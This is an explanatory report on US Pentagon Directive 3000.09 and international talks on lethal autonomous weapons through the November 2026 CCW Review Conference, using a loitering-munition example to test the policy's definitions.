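The munition is semi-autonomous while the link works, but without the link it selects its own targets, because a model of tank is not a specific target group. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons applies only to weapons with no autonomous mode, and this munition has one. The other exemptions don't apply either, because the munition makes lethal attacks and is not defending anything. It therefore needs senior approval before development and again before fielding, even if its makers expect the autonomous mode to be used rarely.

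The link would be the main difficulty at those reviews. A weapon that cannot keep an attack within its commander's intentions must either break off or consult the operator. Because this weapon can no longer consult anybody, it has to recognize on its own when to break off. The reviewers would also want to know what else in the search area resembles the tank, and how long the commander's information about the area stays reliable. They could conclude that the level of human judgment is appropriate for a short search of empty desert but not for a long search of a town.

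A small change in design would avoid the senior review. If the operator chose a particular column of tanks before the link failed, and the munition could attack only that column, it would remain semi-autonomous. So would a version that crashed in a safe place when it lost contact. The distinction is clear enough in theory, but an operator may choose a column from an old picture, and other vehicles may have joined or replaced it by the time the munition arrives. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a commentary from July 2026, raises doubts about whether the categories are precise enough for different kinds of target group and for new uses of AI, and recommends tightening them.

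### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The Pentagon has to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years, and Horowitz gave this as the reason for the 2023 version. He described the changes as "relatively minor clarifications and refinements". Human Rights Watch, which wanted something quite different, agreed that the new text did not radically change the old one. The 2023 version kept the human judgment standard and the two-stage senior review.

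The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon hardly changed between 2012 and 2023. The 2012 wording, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted when the directive came out, referred to intervention "by a human operator", and the 2023 wording has only "an operator". Dropping "human" makes no difference because the new glossary defines an operator as a person.

Some of the changes matter. The 2023 text requires weapons that use AI to be consistent with the ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020. Under those principles, relevant staff must understand how a system works and be able to disengage or deactivate it if it behaves in unintended ways. The 2023 text also set up a working group to support the senior reviewers and to advise the armed services on whether a weapon needs review. It added an exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles, whereas the equivalent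 exemption in 2012 covered only crewed platforms and installations.

Another change affects the loitering munition. The 2012 directive specifically barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting new targets after losing communications. The 2023 version drops that sentence and relies on the general rule that a weapon with any autonomous mode needs senior review, unless another exemption covers it. The munition would have needed approval under either version, but designers had a more explicit warning in the earlier one.

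### The update ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the secretary of defense 90 days to issue an update to Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. It does not specify what the update should change. It attributes "undue bureaucracy" to earlier administrations and calls for faster adoption of AI, which suggests lighter procedures. But it also calls for military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Read literally, that definition would be hard to reconcile with a munition that keeps searching for targets after losing its communications link.

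The order followed a dispute over who sets the limits on military AI. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that in February and March the Pentagon took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic after it refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current frontier models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier model in a fully autonomous weapon. The company's terms were stricter than the directive, which would allow such a weapon if it passed review.

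Within a week, Senator Ruben Gallego objected to a hurried update. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 12 June, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced human judgment. He focused mainly on American interests, asking how the update would prevent friendly fire and whether adversaries might provoke accidents with autonomous weapons so that allies withdraw basing and overflight rights (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). The privacy group EPIC attacked the memorandum more broadly, accusing it in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) of paying only "lip service" to rights and civil liberties.

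Others wanted the update to cover more systems. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. The 2023 directive applies only to weapon systems, so a program that just recommends targets to a human could fall outside its rules, even if the human nearly always accepts the recommendation.

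Some senators want to put parts of the policy into law. A Senate bill, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), would add a section on autonomous weapons and AI to the part of the US Code that governs the armed forces. The bill would set an official policy of maximizing the use of autonomy "to the extent practicable" and add planning and oversight processes. By July a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, Arms Control Today reported, though this does not make them law. A statute would be harder to loosen than a directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite on its own if it notifies the defense committees within 30 days.

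The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. As of 5 December, the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version of the directive. The Pentagon may have issued a revision without publishing it, but there is no public evidence that it has.

The Pentagon is also reorganizing its drone programs. Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, and a 30 November memo set October 2027 as the date for its initial capability, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The command would have powers like those of an armed service. The 2023 directive makes the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defense agencies responsible for designing and testing weapons. If the new command is to develop weapons too, an updated directive would need to include it.

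### Does the Pentagon follow its own AI guidelines?

The best recent evidence comes from *Artificial Intelligence*, a report published on 14 October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The report examined "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's approach to making its AI systems safe and trustworthy. This approach is relevant to Directive 3000.09 because senior reviewers have to check that a weapon using AI is consistent with the Pentagon's ethical principles and its Responsible AI strategy, but the audit did not test compliance with the directive itself.

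The GAO surveyed ten officials from ten different AI projects, including tools for identifying targets and processing surveillance. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), most of the officials had taken at least initial steps to follow the six Responsible AI tenets, which the Pentagon set out in a 2021 memo. But four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment.

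Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to show how common these problems are, and some of the ten were at an early stage. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets are guidance, not binding rules. The answers about monitoring are more worrying if any of the three projects is an autonomous weapon, because the directive itself requires monitoring for changes that could make a weapon fail. NPR does not identify the projects.

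Staffing is a clearer problem. The Pentagon authorized ten posts for its Responsible AI office in 2023 and had filled three by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). The GAO expected the vacancies to remain. It recommended that the Pentagon address the shortage and define the role of the forum where officials settle Responsible AI issues. The Pentagon agreed but had done neither by 22 October. Hegseth had argued in January that the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

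## What have the United States and its allies proposed at the CCW?

In Geneva, US diplomats have presented Directive 3000.09 as a model for other governments. Between November 2017 and March 2019, the United States gave the GGE a series of working papers that all quote the directive. It argued throughout that states should apply existing law and share how they do so. Five allies joined it in proposing a set of principles in 2022, and a sixth joined them in proposing draft articles in 2023. By 2026, the allies disagreed about whether to start negotiating.

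### The US working papers, 2017 to 2019

The first paper, from November 2017, has the same title as the Department of Defense directive. In it, the United States called the law of war a "robust and appropriate framework" for regulating all weapons and argued that using autonomy is not illegal in itself. Like Schmitt and Thurnher, the United States placed the legal duties on people, not weapons.

According to the paper, states are responsible for what their forces do with autonomous weapons, and individuals are responsible if they use them to attack civilians. But "mere accidents or equipment malfunctions" do not violate the law of war, even when civilians die. On that view, there may be no violation when a drone strikes a school bus after misidentifying it as an armored carrier.

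The US paper did not persuade most states. Acheson (2017), in *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?*, reported that most states at the session thought a legally binding instrument was the best option. Lawfare counted 22 countries that wanted a ban by the middle of that month, and doubted that machines could make the split-second judgments the law demands. The US paper addresses this doubt by leaving those judgments to people. It addresses less fully the position of Article 36 (2017), a British group that wanted both new law and stronger national weapons reviews, with the reviews serving as one way to carry out a future international duty of human control. The United States treated reviews as a reason new law was unnecessary.

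In April 2018 came the United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), which argued that states should encourage this technology instead of trying to "stigmatize or ban" it. The paper lists five ways in which autonomy could spare civilians:

- munitions that destroy or disarm themselves after a set time;
- software that searches surveillance video, so that commanders know where civilians are;
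- better estimates of the damage an attack will do;
- more accurate targeting, which allows fewer bombs and smaller warheads;
- defenses that stop incoming rockets, which gives troops time to think before firing back.

The paper's best-known case is the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, which survived seven years and hundreds of sorties until a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. The bridge is a good example of precision but a weak one for autonomous weapons, because a person chose the target. Much the same is true of the video software. A few examples are closer to autonomous weapons, such as the gun that shoots down rockets and a bomb whose submunitions search for armored vehicles, but these attack equipment. The paper gives no example of a machine choosing which people to attack, the use campaigners most want to stop.

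The United States criticized the phrase "human control" in its August 2018 paper, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies*. It argued that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve whatever the machine recommends controls the weapon but exercises hardly any judgment. Taking control away from a person can also sometimes carry out their intentions better. For example, a US Air Force system takes over when a pilot is about to fly into the ground, then returns the controls. The United States concluded that control is a useful means of obeying the law but should not be "an end in itself". Ney repeated this point nine months later.

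The button example shows that control alone is not enough, but it leaves open whether control is necessary. A supporter of meaningful human control could say that "meaningful" is meant to exclude exactly this operator. The Cipher Brief pointed out that the American standard could change as Chinese and Russian capabilities did. The United States opposed writing new international standards for human-machine interaction, arguing that technology would soon make them obsolete.

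The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), the last of the papers, is probably the most useful to a working lawyer because it separates three situations. In the first, an operator picks a target, such as an enemy missile launcher, and the weapon's sensors only help the weapon reach it. This raises no new legal issue. In the second, the machine proposes a target and a person decides. Whether the person may rely on the proposal depends on how often the machine mistakes civilian objects for military ones, whether other information supports the proposal, and how urgent the decision is.

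In the third case, the weapon attacks something its commander did not know about when switching it on. The paper's examples are a system that shoots down incoming projectiles and a field of anti-tank mines in a mountain pass. The commander can satisfy distinction by intending to hit only military objectives and using a weapon reliable enough to do that. The commander can satisfy proportionality by judging the risk to civilians in advance. Warnings, monitoring and self-destruct mechanisms would count as precautions.

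The United States went further here. It suggested that a system that could autonomously target enemy forces entering an area might be more discriminating than a minefield or an artillery barrage, and that using it might be a precaution the commander "should" take. In 2017 the United States had added that having "smart" weapons does not necessarily oblige a state to use them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) explained that its working paper for the last GGE session recommends prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people directly. If the "enemy forces" in the American example are soldiers on foot, the ICRC would ban a weapon that the United States thinks a commander might need to use as a precaution.

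### The joint papers of 2022 and 2023

In March 2022 the United States, together with Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, submitted a non-binding document of principles and good practices. It restated how the law of war applies and recommended measures similar to those in the directive, such as weapons reviews, testing and training.

The 2023 draft articles, which Poland also sponsored, look much more like a treaty. They would prohibit autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause needless suffering or otherwise cannot be used lawfully. They would also bar states from designing autonomous weapons to attack or terrorize civilians, or to conduct attacks that would invariably cause excessive civilian harm or for which nobody in command would be responsible.

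Critics objected that this restates existing law, and they were largely right, since armies are already forbidden to design any weapon to attack civilians. It is hard to think of a weapon that the newer-looking clause on responsibility would prohibit, because the same governments hold that commanders are always responsible for the weapons they use. The loitering munition that loses its link is not on the list either, so its legality would still depend on how reliable it is and what its commander knows.

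A restatement would still have some value because it would put the rules in one document specifically on autonomous weapons, and states that never joined Additional Protocol I, such as the United States, could accept it. But it would require very little of a government that already reviews its weapons.

### The two-tier approach and the case for a treaty

France, Germany, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden proposed a two-tier approach in 2022. States would outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate all other autonomous weapons to preserve human control. The first tier is also narrow, since few generals want weapons they can't control. The second tier differs from the American proposal because it requires states to ensure human control, which the American proposal treats as one of several ways to comply with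 the law.

American allies have used different terms for the role people must play. Britain calls for "context-appropriate human involvement". Australia describes a "system of control", a chain of safeguards that runs from a weapon's design through training and orders to review after use. Both phrases are compatible with a weapon that nobody supervises at the moment it strikes, and in that respect they are closer to "appropriate levels of human judgment" than to the stricter readings of meaningful human control. The GGE's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, tried to combine the terms in a draft that called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In September 2025, delegates were still debating what this meant, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025).

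Austria, which wants a treaty, told other governments in September 2026 that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law, and that a protocol should draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable weapons. Its remarks appear in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a machine-made transcript of preparatory talks. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, also argued for a treaty, telling the Associated Press that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy," in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

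The ICRC's proposal is the most specific. Besides the prohibition on targeting people, it would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. A tank is always one, but a house becomes one only while fighters are using it, and a machine would have to determine whether they are. The restriction would still leave most of the examples in the American paper on humanitarian benefits lawful, including the gun that shoots down rockets. So the ICRC and the United States disagree less about ships' guns and guided bombs than about weapons for fighting infantry or for use in towns. Stop Killer Robots, the campaign coalition, wants the treaty soon, and in August 2026 it cited more than 70 states that supported the GGE's text as a basis for negotiations (Stop Killer Robots 2026).

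### Opposing a ban, opposing a treaty and leaving the form open

France opposes a ban on autonomous weapons as a class but still wants a treaty. Its two-tier approach would allow most of these weapons, and it told the September meeting that the next mandate could be to negotiate an instrument.

Some states go further and oppose any binding treaty. Türkiye, a NATO member, said on 4 September that the group's work should not become the basis for a legally binding instrument, according to a United Nations transcript. Russia sees no convincing argument for any new restrictions and says each state should choose its own methods of human control.

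Three other allies, Japan, South Korea and Britain, did not say in their September statements whether the outcome should be binding. Japan called for rules that can win consensus, South Korea wanted all the major states involved, and Britain asked for a mandate that builds on the group's results. A government might leave the question open because it would accept a treaty or because it does not want to be seen refusing one, and the statements alone do not show which.

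The United States has been clearer about opposing a ban than about what other international rules it would accept. In 2018 it opposed both a ban and new international standards in general. In 2023 it helped write draft articles in treaty language, and in September 2026 it talked about what it would take "to develop an instrument". It has not publicly committed to making that instrument binding.

In the UN General Assembly, the United States has gone from supporting resolutions on LAWS to voting against one. In December 2023, it and its main partners voted for the Assembly's first resolution on the subject, which passed by 152 votes to 4 and asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. In its reply, the United States argued against defining LAWS by "levels" of autonomy, because the legally important questions are how people use a weapon and what they expect it to do. It supported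 a second resolution in 2024. In 2025, under the Trump administration, it voted against a third, alongside Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. More than 150 states voted in favor, and no other NATO member voted against. The resolutions are not legally binding, but the 2025 vote showed a clearer split between the United States and its allies than anything in the working papers.

### What the experts agreed in September 2026

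The GGE adopted its elements late on 4 September. The United States, which had at first resisted a definition during the preceding ten years, praised the agreed characterization as flexible and clear. In November 2017, its *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* had urged the group to identify characteristics instead of negotiating a definition.

Shortly before the adoption, in den Bosch recorded how the group understood the text. The characterization depends on what a system can do, and the group did not adopt proposals to base it on a system's purpose or primary function. A weapon meets the characterization if people have given it only a category of targets, but not if they have chosen a specific group of targets for it. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 draws very nearly the same line, so the loitering munition would be a LAWS under the characterization, as it is an autonomous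 weapon under the directive.

In den Bosch told the September meeting that the elements require control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law, and specify how people exercise them. Italy added that people may exercise them "directly or indirectly". The elements therefore include both of the competing terms, "control" and "judgment". The United States had called "human control" a misplaced focus in 2018, but it now spoke of "the necessity for control and human judgment in upholding compliance". This is a smaller concession than it sounds, because the text ties control to obeying the law, and the 2018 paper had already accepted control as a useful means to that end. Türkiye read the references even more narrowly, saying that they create no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct control of a weapon in every phase of its use.

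Supporters of a treaty thought the text had lost a good deal. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing. Panama regretted the absence of ethical considerations and of practical guidance on how to apply judgment and control. In a paper written before the session, the ICRC (2026) had asked for the characterization and the draft prohibitions to be kept and not weakened.

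Some of the draft's wording became stronger. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that some participants objected in January that the draft only recommended legal reviews. By September the paragraph on reviews used "must", though Türkiye insisted that this reflected each state's existing obligations and added none. Participants in January also wanted an explicit prohibition on weapons that target people, and the ICRC was still asking in August for one to be added.

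France and the United States named some of the same unresolved questions, including when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. That question matters at least as much as the definition, because a learning system may change every few weeks. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the report understated the progress states had made but was enough to begin negotiations.

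### The Review Conference of November 2026

The experts asked the Review Conference to endorse the elements and decide what the group should do next. Seven countries wanted negotiations to begin: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. They included a NATO member, Belgium, and a close American partner, New Zealand. By the middle of the week, the Stop Killer Robots campaign had counted 98 states in support of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

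On the opening day, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* that the United States and Russia looked set to oppose launching negotiations on legally binding rules. The United States reportedly wanted five years of work towards a non-binding text. In its public statement in September, it had asked for a multi-year mandate with more sessions each year, subgroups on legal and technical issues, and voluntary exchanges about national practice, but did not specify five years or a legal form.

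Britain, France and Germany reportedly backed negotiations that would leave the form of the outcome open. This is consistent with France's statement in September, which offered to negotiate but also to work with others on any mandate that could win consensus. Britain had not mentioned negotiations then, so it either changed its position or had not yet made it public. A working paper by Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore pointed, according to Panama, to Article 8 of the convention as another option. Under that article, a majority of parties can have a conference convened to consider a proposed protocol. Stop Killer Robots also suggested a formal proposal if consensus on a mandate failed. A single state could not veto talks held this way, but it could probably still veto the adoption of their result, given how the parties have treated consensus since 1980.

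The conference was due to end on 20 November but ran into the early hours of the 21st. It ended with an agreement that the GGE would spend two more years elaborating an instrument, with the legal form undecided. The word "elaborate" was a compromise because it suggests drafting but does not commit anyone to negotiate a treaty. The United States had used similar language in September, when it spoke of "the elaboration of an instrument".

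Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half full or half empty. In September she had urged governments to move to negotiations on a binding instrument, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2026), a transcript of the opening of the preparatory talks. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. Reports from before the conference make that plausible, though the final decision does not show which government insisted on which words. Washington had reportedly wanted five years and a promise that the text would be non-binding, but it got two years and no such promise. Its European allies had reportedly wanted the word "negotiate", but they got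 drafting work without it.
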